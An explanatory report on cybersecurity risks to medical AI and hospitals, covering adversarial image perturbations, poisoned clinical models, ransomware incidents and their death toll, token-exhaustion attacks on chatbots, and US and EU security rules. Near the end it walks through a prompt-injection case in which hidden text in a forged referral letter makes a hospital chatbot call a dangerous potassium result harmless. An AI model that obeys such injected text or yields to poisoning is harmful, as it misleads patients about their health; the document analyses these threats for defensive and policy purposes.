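Tiny changes to an image can change a model's diagnosis because the model adds up their effects. Suppose a simple skin-cancer model multiplies the brightness of each of 50,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001, then adds the results to get a score, with anything above 0.5 meaning cancer. An attacker makes every pixel brighter or darker by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, always in the direction that lowers the score. Each change lowers the score by only 0.00001, but together they lower it by 0.5, so a score of 0.8 becomes 0.3. The photo looks the same to a doctor, but the model classifies the mole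 as harmless.

An attacker usually needs the model, or a good imitation of it, to calculate those directions. Getting one is easy if anyone can download the model and harder if the model is behind a login.

Defences often make the model less accurate on unaltered images. Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, tested several defences on skin images. Including altered images in the training data cut the success of attacks by 58%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell by 12%. Combining this with filters that compress or smooth the image blocked 72% of altered images. The paper reports that this combination reduced accuracy by only 3%, but also that the model kept 89% of its original accuracy, which would be an 11% loss. This was a small study on one type of image, so the figures are only a rough guide.

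These invisible changes are less dangerous if a radiologist also reads the image, because the tumour is still visible. An attacker who adds or removes a tumour can mislead the radiologist as well. Mirsky and colleagues demonstrated this with CT scans of the lungs in 2019. They also intercepted scans inside a hospital, with its permission, which was possible because the scans crossed the internal network unencrypted. Image generators have since made convincing fakes easier to produce. Zuo and colleagues made their synthetic X-rays with a version of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, adapted to chest X-rays.

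Standard controls can protect a scan that stays within the hospital. It can encrypt scans in transit and have the scanner sign each one, so that the AI server rejects any that someone altered on the way. Neither measure helps when a patient uploads a photo of a mole from her phone, because she can edit it first and the server has no trusted original to compare it with. She would rarely have a reason to fake the photo unless a false result could get her a drug, an insurance payment or an earlier operation.

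### Whether criminals have done this

None of these studies reports a case of a criminal tampering with a medical AI model. Abtahi and colleagues describe their eight scenarios as projections, "not documented incidents", and researchers carried out the other attacks as experiments.

The lack of known cases is more reassuring if attacks are likely to become public. If criminals had carried out ten attacks, each with a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance that all ten stayed secret would be about 0.1%, so the lack of known cases would be strong evidence against ten attacks. If each had only a 5% chance, that figure would be about 60%, and the lack of known cases would be weak evidence.

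The chance of detecting a poisoned model may well be low, because its mistakes look like ordinary errors, and doctors already expect some of those. Abtahi and colleagues estimate, from judgement rather than measurement, that a hospital would typically take 6 to 12 months to detect an attack, and sometimes years. They also argue that privacy laws make it harder to compare patients' records for suspicious patterns, although they acknowledge that US and European rules allow such comparisons for security purposes.

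One proposed defense is to compare the answers of models from different developers and look for groups of patients about whom the models suddenly disagree. This could reveal an attack on one developer, but not an attack on data that all the models share. Nobody has tested it in a hospital.

Criminals' motives give a better reason to think such attacks are rare. A model that misses tumours earns a criminal no money by itself. An extortionist has to tell the hospital about the attack to be paid, but someone who profits from altered advice, such as a seller whose drug the model recommends, has good reason to keep it secret. The lack of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence that extortion by model tampering is uncommon, but much weaker evidence about fraud or sabotage. Abtahi and colleagues' conclusion that the question is "not if data poisoning will occur in clinical AI, but when" is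 more certain than their evidence allows.

A gang that has gained access to a hospital's AI server could also falsely claim to have changed the model and demand money to reveal how. If the hospital has a signed copy of the model stored elsewhere, it can compare the files in minutes. Otherwise, it may have to stop using the model until it can get a clean copy.

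## Ransomware and the loss of AI services

Ransomware can disable a medical AI service by locking the computers it runs on or the records it reads, without altering the model. Hospitals have far more experience of ransomware than of model tampering. According to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*, annual ransomware attacks on US healthcare organisations more than doubled from 2016 to 2021, and nearly 75% of the attacks on hospitals affected patient care.

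### From break-in to ransom demand

The criminals who break in often use software that someone else wrote. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, in *Hacked to Pieces?*, describe a common business model called ransomware as a service, in which programmers write the ransomware and other criminals pay to use it. An attack usually has five steps:

| Step | What the gang does | What can interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
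| Entry | Logs in with a stolen password, tricks an employee into running malware, or exploits a software flaw | Patching and multi-factor authentication |
| Spread | Moves from the first computer to the servers, looking for administrator passwords and backups | Network segmentation and least privilege |
| Theft | Copies records to its own computers | Outbound filtering and monitoring |
| Locking | Encrypts the files on every computer it can reach | Disconnecting computers quickly |
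| Demand | Asks for money to unlock the files and keep the stolen data private | Offline backups, but only against the first threat |

A ransomware gang copies the data before locking any systems, because locked screens reveal the break-in. A software patch or a second login step can prevent the attack. Network segmentation may confine it to the billing office, for example, so that the servers behind a patient chatbot keep running. An offline backup matters only after the other controls have failed.

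### Why encryption doesn't help and backups help only partly

Ransomware typically uses the same combination of AES and public-key encryption that can protect patients' files, but only the attackers have the private key.

A hospital that has encrypted its files is just as vulnerable to ransomware, because ransomware can encrypt files it can't read. As a simplified example, the hospital might encrypt numbers by adding 5, and a gang might encrypt them by multiplying by 3. The hospital stores a 4 as 9, and the gang turns the 9 into 27. If the hospital uses its own key to subtract 5, it gets 22 instead of 4. It has to divide by 3 first, but it doesn't have the gang's key.

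Encryption at rest does not stop ransomware, and adding another layer does not help, because encryption limits who can read a file and ransomware only needs permission to change it. Any account that can save a patient's record can also replace it with a scrambled version. The hospital can reduce this danger by limiting which accounts may change files.

Backups allow a hospital to recover without the gang's key, provided the gang can't reach them. If a backup server accepts the same administrator password as everything else, an intruder with that password can erase the backups before locking the files. An offline backup avoids this because it isn't connected to the network. Some storage systems offer similar protection by preventing anyone, even an administrator, from changing a copy before a set date.

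Recovery from a good backup is still slow. Copying back 200 terabytes at one gigabyte a second takes more than two days. The hospital also has to find out how the gang got in, or the gang can return the same way. If the gang got in nine days before it locked the files, the backups from those nine days may contain its tools. Johnson Memorial, a hospital that refused to pay after an attack in October 2021, disconnected its systems and rebuilt them. Its staff kept records on paper for a month, according to KFF Health News' *What One Hospital's Slow Recovery From a Cyberattack Means for Patients*.

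Restoring records from a backup doesn't remove the gang's copy, and a hospital that pays the ransom gets only a promise that the gang will delete it. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the BlackCat gang published photographs of breast cancer patients, naked from the waist up, which it had stolen from Lehigh Valley Health Network in the United States. In Finland, a hacker stole therapy notes from the psychotherapy provider Vastaamo and blackmailed patients directly. The review links that case to a patient's suicide. Criminals could also publish stolen conversations with a health chatbot or use them for blackmail, even after the provider had restored the chatbot from a backup.

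### Change Healthcare, 2024

BlackCat was also behind the attack on Change Healthcare, a company that passes claims and payments between US doctors, pharmacies and insurers. Andrew Witty, then chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, gave the fullest official account in his Senate testimony on 1 May 2024.

According to *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (Witty, 2024), criminals used stolen login details on 12 February to enter a portal that gave staff remote access to their work computers. The portal did not have multi-factor authentication. The criminals moved through Change's systems, copied data and launched the ransomware on the morning of 21 February. Witty told senators that the company was still trying to understand why the portal lacked multi-factor authentication (MPR News, *Change Healthcare cyberattack was due to a lack of multifactor authentication*, 2024).

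A second login step would probably have stopped criminals who had only a password, though they might have found another way in. UnitedHealth had other defenses, and Witty said the company repelled an attempted intrusion every 70 seconds, or more than 450,000 a year, but attackers need only one attempt to succeed.

The company didn't know how the gang had got in, so it cut all connections to Change's data centres. Witty said this stopped the malware from spreading and that there was no evidence of it elsewhere in UnitedHealth. But it also cut off customers, so pharmacists had to submit claims by hand, and some medical practices struggled to pay their staff because they had stopped receiving payments.

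Specialists replaced thousands of laptops, changed passwords and keys, and rebuilt the data centre network. By 7 March, 15 days after the ransomware ran, 99% of the pharmacies that had used Change could process claims again. Payments recovered more slowly and were at 86% of their earlier level when Witty testified, ten weeks after the attack.

Witty ordered a $22 million ransom payment (Southwick, 2024). He told senators at the hearing that protecting people's health information had guided his decisions, including how to deal with the demand. Even after the payment, the company's experts were still searching the internet for the stolen data when he testified.

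Change took much longer to establish how many people were affected. Its first report to the US health department, in July 2024, listed 500 people, which is the minimum for a public listing and served as a placeholder, according to HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions*. The company later estimated 190 million, and in August 2025 the official list showed 192.7 million (PYMNTS's *US Health Dept Says UnitedHealth Hack Impacted 192.7 Million Consumers’ Data*). That is more than half the US population. Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare data breach toll reaches 192.7 million* reports that a company spokesperson called this the final total. Not all of these people had a full medical history stolen, and at the time of the hearing the company had found no sign that the thieves took doctors' charts.

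Rahi and colleagues put the cost of the breach at $2.4 billion, about 100 times the ransom. This helps explain why victims pay, although Change paid and still had to rebuild its systems. By late April 2024, UnitedHealth had advanced more than $6.5 billion to doctors and hospitals in early payments and interest-free loans, so that figure measures the cash the attack delayed rather than losses.

According to the HIPAA Journal, a court has allowed Nebraska's attorney general to proceed with a lawsuit over the breach, which he says exposed the data of nearly half the state's residents.

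### Guadeloupe, November 2026

The University Hospital of Guadeloupe, the largest on a French Caribbean island of about 380,000 people, lost its computers and telephones on the evening of Saturday 21 November 2026. The hospital was moving to a new site at the time (Journal du Net, *Le CHU de la Guadeloupe déclenche le plan blanc après une cyberattaque*, 2026). It activated its emergency plan and postponed less urgent care (Loupia, *Une cyberattaque frappe le CHU de Guadeloupe en plein déménagement*, 2026).

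Ransomware is known to disrupt hospital care. Antoniuk (2026), in *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital*, reports that an attack encrypted the hospital's databases. The hospital cancelled some operations, consultations and scans, suspended radiotherapy for safety reasons, and cancelled Monday's chemotherapy. Emergency care, dialysis and urgent heart procedures continued. On Tuesday, staff still couldn't open electronic records, and couriers were carrying papers between departments.

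France's cybersecurity agency said the incident appeared to involve ransomware. It was investigating whether the attackers had entered through an IT supplier reportedly compromised months earlier. If so, the hospital's own login checks may have made little difference, because suppliers often have legitimate connections to their customers' systems. By 25 November, nobody had publicly established who was responsible or whether they had stolen any data. On the Monday, the hospital said it had received no ransom demand and would not pay one.

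The hospital's management said the new site's computers had stronger protection and that the disruption was easier to handle there, although no outsider has confirmed this. The hospital asked patients to bring paper copies of their prescriptions and test results. A patient who keeps her medication list only in an app connected to the hospital might not have a copy to bring.

A group calling itself Scarlettgroup threatened to publish medical records it claimed to have stolen from Bordeaux University Hospital. The hospital said patient care continued as normal, and it had not confirmed the theft. If the group does have the records, even perfect backups could not stop it from publishing them.

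### Deaths in attacked hospitals

A hospital under attack turns some patients away, and those who still come may be sicker or healthier than usual. A simple comparison of death rates could therefore misstate how many patients die because of the attack. The best study avoids much of this problem by looking at people who were already in hospital when the attack began.

*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked attacks from 2016 to 2021 to claims from Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for people over 65. McGlave's earlier draft of the paper counted 74 attacks on 163 hospitals. Patients still in hospital on a given day are usually sicker than those who went home in the weeks before, and at similar hospitals that had not been attacked, their death rate was about 2.8 percentage points higher. At attacked hospitals, this gap was about 1.2 points wider, and the researchers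 attribute the increase to the attacks.

After adjusting for patients' age, illnesses and treatment, they obtained these estimates. The ranges follow from the study's standard errors:

| Comparison group | Average death rate in hospital | Increase during an attack | 95% range | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar hospitals elsewhere in the same state | 3.74% | 1.27 points | 0.41 to 2.13 | 34% |
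| Hospitals attacked at least five weeks later | 3.64% | 1.40 points | 0.52 to 2.28 | 38% |

There was about one extra death for every 70 to 80 Medicare patients who were in hospital when an attack began. Straw and colleagues report the study's total as 69 to 76 deaths over six years, or roughly one a month. The true number for all patients is probably higher because the study left out younger people and those with other insurance.

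The evidence that attacks kill patients is fairly strong, but the size of the effect is uncertain. When Neprash and colleagues left out the two largest attacks, the first estimate fell to 1.15 points and was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level, while the second fell to 1.26 points and remained significant. The earlier draft by McGlave and colleagues put the first estimate at 0.77 points, so the result depends partly on details of the analysis. The draft also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days, so some of the patients may have died soon afterwards even without an attack.

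Attacks also reduced the number of patients treated by 17% to 24% in the first week, and numbers recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* found that rural and urban hospitals lost similar shares of their admissions, but rural hospitals lost more of their outpatient visits (35.3% against 22.0%). Rural patients also have fewer alternatives. Straw and colleagues cite a finding that the nearest hospital not under attack was four to seven times farther from rural hospitals than from urban ones.

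Studies of WannaCry, ransomware that spread through England's National Health Service in 2017, have produced different results on mortality. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, found about 6% fewer admissions a day at infected hospitals but no difference in mortality. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that affected hospitals had a higher mortality index that year. This is weak evidence of harm from the attack, because it was a side finding that covered the whole year, while defenders halted WannaCry within a day. Hospitals with neglected computers may also have had other problems that raised their death rates.

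### Effects on neighbouring hospitals

Patients who can't use an attacked hospital often go to the next one. In May 2021, ransomware disrupted four hospitals in San Diego for four weeks. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied 19,857 visits to two nearby emergency departments that the attack had not infected:

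| | Four weeks before | During the attack | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without seeing a clinician | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment area | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

Stroke patients did not wait longer for a brain scan, so staff protected at least one urgent service. Daily visits stayed well above their earlier level after the attack ended, which suggests that some of the increase had another cause. The study had no comparison city, so it could not separate the attack's effect from other causes.

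Pham, Loo and colleagues (2024), in *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes*, studied cardiac arrests in the same two hospitals. Among patients whose hearts stopped before they reached hospital, 4 of 10 survived with good brain function before the attack and 1 of 22 during it. The rate then returned to about 41%. Longer ambulance journeys could explain the drop, but the researchers lacked complete data on journey times. With only ten patients in the first group, the true rate before the attack could plausibly have been anywhere from 12% to 74%. The study can't reliably estimate how many people die in neighbouring hospitals, but its finding is a good reason to study more attacks.

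Larger studies found smaller effects. Abouk and Powell (2024) examined attacks in California from 2014 to 2020 in *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals*. Chief Healthcare Executive (2024) reports that eight attacks disrupted 15 hospitals and that nearby emergency departments were busier for up to four weeks, though inpatient admissions at nearby hospitals did not change significantly. Emergency visits rose by up to 7%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital ransomware attacks spike volumes at nearby EDs, study finds*.

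Neprash and colleagues found no detectable rise in deaths among patients already in neighbouring hospitals. For the nearest hospitals, the estimate was 0.03 points, but its standard error was so large that the data can't rule out an increase of nearly a quarter. Pham's patients, in contrast, were still on their way to hospital, so a diverted ambulance could harm them more.

### Losing a tool that staff and patients rely on

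None of these mortality studies measured the loss of an AI tool, but they show what can happen when hospitals lose other digital tools. Straw and colleagues collected 316 reported harms from a review of 59 studies and a search of Reddit. In some hospitals, clinicians reconstructed chemotherapy doses from memory. Patients with diabetes reported losing access to their glucose sensors, and other patients couldn't get regular prescriptions. The collection shows the kinds of harm that can occur, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do, because most of the studies were qualitative and nobody independently investigated each Reddit post.

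AI could plausibly make such losses worse. A pharmacist who has relied on an assistant for three years to spot dangerous drug combinations may be slower and less accurate without it. A hospital can prepare by keeping printed protocols and having staff work without the assistant for a day, which would also reveal tasks that nobody remembers how to do. Patients also need a way to get help that doesn't depend on the same systems. An app that tells people to phone the clinic during an outage would not have helped in Guadeloupe, where the phones failed too.

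A service hosted outside a hospital may keep working when the hospital's own servers fail. When a server outage hit Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire in November 2026, patients could still use its online portal to see their health information and contact their doctors' offices (Topping, 2026, *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident*). The hospital had not said whether the cause was a cyberattack. A separately hosted AI assistant might also stay online, but it would be less useful, and possibly misleading, if it could no longer receive new test results.

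With outside hosting, one company's failure can also affect many hospitals. This has already happened with ordinary cloud services. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438* describes attacks on a radiotherapy company that affected more than 40 health systems using its cloud storage. At one of them, Yale New Haven Health, over 200 cancer patients could not get treatment for more than a week.

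A similar failure at an AI company is expected but has not been documented. Some AI assistants already depend on the same intermediary, however. Claude and Copilot Health, for example, both reach medical records through HealthEx. An attack on HealthEx could cut both off from the record of a patient who keeps one as a backup for the other. A hospital that buys two AI tools should therefore check whether they use the same model or cloud provider.

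### Exhausting a service with costly questions

Criminals can also shut out patients without breaking in. In a denial-of-service attack, they send a service so many requests that it can't answer genuine ones. Websites have faced such attacks for decades, but a language model may be easier to overwhelm because the computing power it needs depends heavily on how much text it reads and writes.

A server that produces 5,000 tokens a second can answer ten patients every second if an ordinary answer takes 500 tokens. A request that led to 50,000 tokens of output would take as much computing as 100 ordinary answers, so six such requests a minute would use the server's entire capacity. A firewall that counts connections would not flag six a minute as unusual.

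The company can limit the length of each answer and the amount of computing each account may use. With a limit of 1,000 tokens per answer, the attacker would need 300 requests a minute, which is much easier to notice and block. But the limit could also cut short the answer to a patient who asks for a full explanation of a long hospital letter. If a company rents its model and pays by the token, its service could stay online while the bill grows, until the company reaches a spending limit and the service stops. The danger follows from how these models work, but the hospital studies did not measure it.

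### Bringing an AI service back

After an ordinary break-in, a hospital has to show that its restored programs are free of malware. For an AI service, it also has to compare the model, system prompt, guardrail settings and document store with signed copies kept offline. It should also replace the orchestrator's keys.

A restored assistant can still give dangerous advice if its records are out of date. Suppose the woman with high potassium comes to the hospital during the outage, and a doctor stops her lisinopril and writes this on paper. A week later the hospital restores its database from a backup made before the attack. The backup has a valid signature but still lists lisinopril as a current medication, so the assistant could remind her to take it. Staff need to enter the paper notes before they reconnect the assistant, even if patients are impatient to have it back.

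## What health security rules require of AI systems

Hospitals install backups, firewalls and login checks partly because the law requires them to protect patients' data. The law usually requires precautions that are reasonable given the organisation's size and risks, or lists particular measures. An organisation that takes those precautions complies even if an attack succeeds, since no hospital could promise to prevent every break-in.

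Compliance therefore does not guarantee protection. A clinic can follow every rule and still lose its records to a gang that exploits a previously unknown flaw. Even without a legal requirement, a chatbot company that no health security law covers may encrypt everything because its customers expect it.

### Required and addressable measures

The main US rule is the Security Rule under HIPAA, a 1996 health insurance law. It applies to health plans, most healthcare providers, the clearinghouses that pass data between providers and insurers, and "business associates", which are suppliers that handle patient data for any of these. Lena Health, Serviceaide and Xsolis all handled patient data for hospitals, so the rule normally applies to companies like them.

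The rule sorts many of its measures into "required" and "addressable". Every organisation must carry out a required measure, such as analysing its risks. Encryption is addressable. According to HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), an organisation deals with it in three steps:

1. It assesses whether encryption is reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances.
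2. If so, it encrypts.
3. If not, it writes down why, and uses an equivalent measure if one is reasonable.

So "addressable" doesn't mean optional. Paula Stannard directs the Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rule for the US health department (HHS). She said in TechTarget's *OCR director defends HIPAA updates* that some organisations "treat addressable as optional and just don't do it", especially small and medium-sized providers.

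HHS wrote the HIPAA Security Rule in 2003 and last revised it in 2013. The rule requires organisations to verify who is logging in, but it doesn't mention multi-factor authentication. Criminals broke into Change Healthcare through a portal that didn't have multi-factor authentication.

### The January 2025 proposal

In January 2025, HHS proposed to end the distinction and make nearly every measure compulsory. HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Strengthen Cybersecurity* lists the main duties, all of which would apply to suppliers as well as hospitals:

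- Encrypt patient data at rest and in transit, with limited exceptions.
- Use multi-factor authentication, also with limited exceptions.
- Divide the network into segments.
- Scan for software flaws every six months, and hire or assign someone to attempt a break-in (a penetration test) every year.
- Have written procedures for restoring certain systems within 72 hours.
- Audit compliance every year, and get yearly written proof from each supplier that its technical controls are in place.

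These duties would address the failures behind many known thefts, but a yearly check can miss a brief failure. For example, Catholic Health's database at Serviceaide was open to the public for less than seven weeks.

The department bases its case on the growth of hacking. HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM* reports that the number of large breaches, those affecting at least 500 people, rose by 102% from 2018 to 2023, while the number of people affected rose by 1,002%. The average large breach therefore affected more than five times as many people in 2023 as in 2018.

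The proposal also has a short discussion of AI. Hospitals would have to include in their technology inventory any AI software that handles patient data, and consider in their risk analysis how much patient data the software can reach and who receives its output. HHS warns that generative AI has revealed names from its training data and that criminals use AI to write better phishing messages. The discussion doesn't mention prompt injection or data poisoning.

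None of this is law yet, and the 2013 rule remains in force. HHS had planned to finish the new rule in May 2026, but in July it moved the proposal to its list of long-term actions, with a new target of July 2027, according to Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026). Clark Hill, a law firm, notes that the date is an estimate and that HHS has given no reason for the delay. In *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026), Troutman Pepper Locke considers a heavily revised version the most likely outcome and adoption of the original text the least likely.

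### Cost, time and flexibility

Hospitals mostly accept the aims of the proposal but object to its cost. In December 2025, more than 100 hospital systems and associations asked HHS to withdraw it immediately. In a letter published on the website of the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP, 2025), they called the provisions "crushing and unprecedented" and asked for flexible standards that suit organisations of different sizes. The signatories included Yale New Haven Health, whose cancer patients had missed treatment after an attack on a supplier, so some of the opposition comes from hospitals that have seen the damage.

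HHS put the first-year cost at $9 billion, according to Alston & Bird's *HIPAA Security Rule* (2025). Critics think this is too low. The department allowed two hours for the annual audit, a figure that many of the 4,700 public comments singled out. EHR Association's *The Security Snooze Button* (2026), from a trade group of companies that make health record software, estimates more than 12,700 hours of work for a single developer, or about six people working full-time for a year. The group's members would have to do this work, so they have an interest in a high estimate, but two hours is hard to defend for a hospital with thousands of devices.

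Hospitals would have 240 days from publication to comply: 60 days until the rule takes effect and 180 more to meet it. HHS argues this is enough because most of the duties already exist in some form. The EHR Association wants at least 18 months for the hardest duties, since some equipment can't support multi-factor authentication and hospitals would have to replace it.

Stannard responded to such complaints by saying "there's a very high cost of doing nothing", including ransoms, repairs and lawsuits. Russell Teague, a security executive, told TechTarget that the proposal contains little that hospitals shouldn't already have, and that banks and retailers also once called such rules impossible. But he said that nobody has the money. The two sides disagree more about who should pay for the controls, and how soon, than about which controls hospitals need.

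The proposal's estimated first-year cost is nearly four times the $2.4 billion that the Change Healthcare breach cost, so it would have to prevent a lot of crime to pay for itself. That comparison leaves out the strongest reason to spend the money, which is that patients die when ransomware disables a hospital. Help for the poorest hospitals would also weaken the objection to the cost. According to Tamang, an executive order of June 2026 directs federal agencies to make security tools easier to get for operators such as rural hospitals, and to find out whether grants could pay for AI that detects software flaws.

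The HHS proposal would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without defining them, an omission the EHR Association criticises in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026). A small clinic can't easily tell whether its software qualifies. But if HHS had named RSA and elliptic curves, the rule might have tied hospitals to methods that are due for replacement. The proposal cites federal guidance that encourages organisations to start planning their move to post-quantum methods.

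### Records that leave HIPAA's reach

Whether HIPAA protects health information depends on which organisation holds it and whom that organisation is working for. HIPAA protects the potassium result of the woman who takes lisinopril when the result is in her hospital's system. If she connects her record to a consumer chatbot, HIPAA usually doesn't protect the copy that the chatbot company receives, because the company is working for her and not for the hospital. The same company may fall under HIPAA when a hospital hires it to run an assistant for patients. Amazon's assistant is a mixed case because One Medical is a healthcare provider.

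According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), federal rules against "information blocking" generally stop hospitals from vetting an app that a patient chooses to receive a copy of her data, so a hospital may not know whether the app encrypts the copy.

The Security Rule proposal is still pending, but HHS published a final update to HIPAA's separate Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026. From 19 July 2027, providers must supply a patient's record through her health app, free of charge, if their systems can readily do so, according to *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* (Hellman, 2026). They will have 15 days instead of 30, and they may not demand burdensome proof of identity, such as a notarised form, when an easier method is practicable. This is good for patients who have waited weeks for their test results. However, hospitals will need an identity check that is easy for patients and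 hard for impostors, and more records will end up with companies outside HIPAA.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, oversees most of these companies. It has two main tools.

The first power of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is its general authority to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that tells patients it stores no chat histories, and then stores them, risks an FTC case. But the FTC doesn't inspect chatbots before launch, so it normally acts after patients have relied on the claim.

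The second is the Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires companies outside HIPAA to tell customers and the FTC about a breach of unsecured health data. The FTC's *Statement of the Commission On Breaches by Health Apps* (2021) said that the rule covers apps that can combine information from several sources, such as a user's entries and her fitness tracker. It also said that disclosing health data without the user's permission counts as a breach, even if no hacker is involved. The FTC withdrew this statement in 2026. Its *Rescission of Policy Statement* says that a 2024 revision of the rule had superseded the statement, so health apps are still subject to the rule.

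An assistant that combines conversations with connected medical records very probably falls under the rule, but a chatbot that only answers typed questions may not. The FTC's best-known health cases, against GoodRx, BetterHelp and Cerebral, were about companies that shared patients' data with advertisers, so they are of little help in predicting how the agency would judge a company's defences against criminals.

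The notification rule also covers only data. If an attacker gets a chatbot to reveal another patient's diagnosis, the company probably has to report it, but the rule doesn't require a report when an attacker makes the chatbot recommend a dangerous dose, because no data has been taken.

### Software that counts as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can check a product's security before it reaches patients only if the product is a medical device that needs FDA review. Since 2023, section 524B of the US food and drug law has placed three main duties on makers of devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. They must have a plan for finding and fixing flaws after the sale, design the device to be secure and supply patches, and give the FDA a list of the device's software components. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, the maker can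 use the list to quickly tell which devices contain it.

In draft guidance published in January 2025, the FDA asks makers of medical AI to consider data poisoning, model theft or inversion, leaks of training data, and inputs crafted to make the model give a wrong result. The draft doesn't list prompt injection by name, and guidance of this kind doesn't bind companies.

Much patient-facing software escapes these duties, because US law decides what a device is mainly by what its maker intends it to do:

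| Software | Does the FDA normally review it? |
|---|---|
| An app that encourages exercise or better sleep | No, because Congress excluded such software in 2016 |
| A program that only stores and displays medical records | Generally no, if it doesn't interpret them |
| A symptom checklist that suggests possible conditions and when to see a doctor | It may be a device, but the FDA has chosen not to enforce the requirements |
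| A general chatbot whose maker says it is not for diagnosis or treatment | Usually not |
| Software that examines a photo of a mole for cancer | Yes |

Congress also excluded some software that advises doctors, provided the doctor can check the reasons for each recommendation. The exclusion doesn't cover software that advises patients. But OpenAI described ChatGPT Health at its launch as not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and such a statement can keep a product out of review even if many people use it to interpret their symptoms. The harm a manipulated answer can do depends on how people use the product, so the legal category is a poor guide to the risk.

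### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act names attacks on AI in the law itself. Article 15 says that high-risk AI systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against four kinds of attack:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with ready-made components used in training
- inputs designed to make the model err
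- attacks on confidentiality

Article 15 doesn't list prompt injection, but text that makes a chatbot recommend the wrong drug is clearly an input designed to make the model err. A company couldn't satisfy the article with encryption alone. But the article sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed, and no known defence stops every prompt injection, so regulators and courts will have to decide how much resistance is enough.

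An amendment postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as triage of emergency patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices (The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A general chatbot may fall outside both groups, for the same reason that it falls outside FDA regulation. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, still applies to it and requires "appropriate" security for personal data, including encryption where suitable.

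Until these duties apply, the most specific advice on medical AI is voluntary. Tamang describes November 2025 guidance from the Health Sector Coordinating Council's cybersecurity group, a coalition of more than 400 US healthcare organisations. The group lists model poisoning, corrupted data and adversarial attacks as threats, and calls for AI-enabled devices that are secure by design and for plans to respond to attacks.

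### A chatbot that passes the encryption and access rules

Suppose a US hospital runs a chatbot that explains lab results and already meets the technical duties in the 2025 proposal. Someone sends the hospital a forged referral letter for the woman with high potassium, and a clerk scans it into her record. Hidden text in the letter instructs the chatbot to call her result harmless.

| Rule | How the hospital complies | What happens to the hidden text |
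|---|---|---|
| Encryption in transit | TLS on every connection | TLS delivers it unaltered |
| Encryption at rest | AES on the database | The system decrypts it for the model |
| Multi-factor authentication | She enters a code from her phone | It reaches her because she is the real patient |
| Network segmentation | Only the orchestrator can reach the records | The orchestrator fetches it with the rest of her record |
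| Backups | Staff test them every six months | The backup contains it too |

The chatbot can meet all five rules and still tell her not to worry. None of the controls has failed, because each checks only a connection, a person or a file, and the attack is in the letter's text.

A lawyer could object that the hospital hasn't complied with the whole Security Rule, which also requires it to analyse its risks and protect patient data against threats it can reasonably anticipate. After years of published attacks, a hospital can hardly call prompt injection unforeseeable. This argument is good if the hospital never considered the threat, but weaker if it did, added a guardrail and recorded the remaining risk as acceptable, because the rule requires hospitals to reduce risk to a reasonable level, not eliminate it. The rule also protects the integrity of the patient's health information, but her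 recorded potassium level is still correct and only the chatbot's explanation of it is wrong.

The yearly penetration test could expose the weakness only if the testers attack through documents and the chat as well as the network. The proposal's discussion of AI does not require them to, so a hospital that wants this test has to write it into the contract.

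## Are standard controls enough? The argument step by step

Someone who trusts standard controls can accept that hidden text in a letter would fool the hospital's chatbot and still doubt that a criminal would bother to send it. The case for relying on these controls has four premises:

1. Criminals take the cheapest route to what they want.
2. The cheapest route into a medical AI service is ordinary intrusion, through a stolen password, an unpatched server or an open database.
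3. Standard controls close that route.
4. Attacks on the model itself first need access, which the same controls deny.

If all four premises are true, a company that maintains its standard controls has reduced the risk from criminals to an acceptable level. The argument allows for an occasional successful attack, so a single successful experiment doesn't refute it. It fails for a particular service if any of the premises is often false for that service.

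### What the criminal is after

Verizon found a financial motive in 99% of healthcare breaches, which is good evidence that most attackers weigh effort against profit. A gang that wants patient records has no reason to spend months poisoning training data if it can get the database with one phishing message.

But some criminals have to influence the assistant itself, because a copied database is little use to them. One may want a prescription renewed, and another may want a chatbot to recommend the supplement he sells. Their easiest route may be the chat or the document store, even if the hospital has left a server unpatched. A dismissed technician with a grudge may not care how much effort an attack takes.

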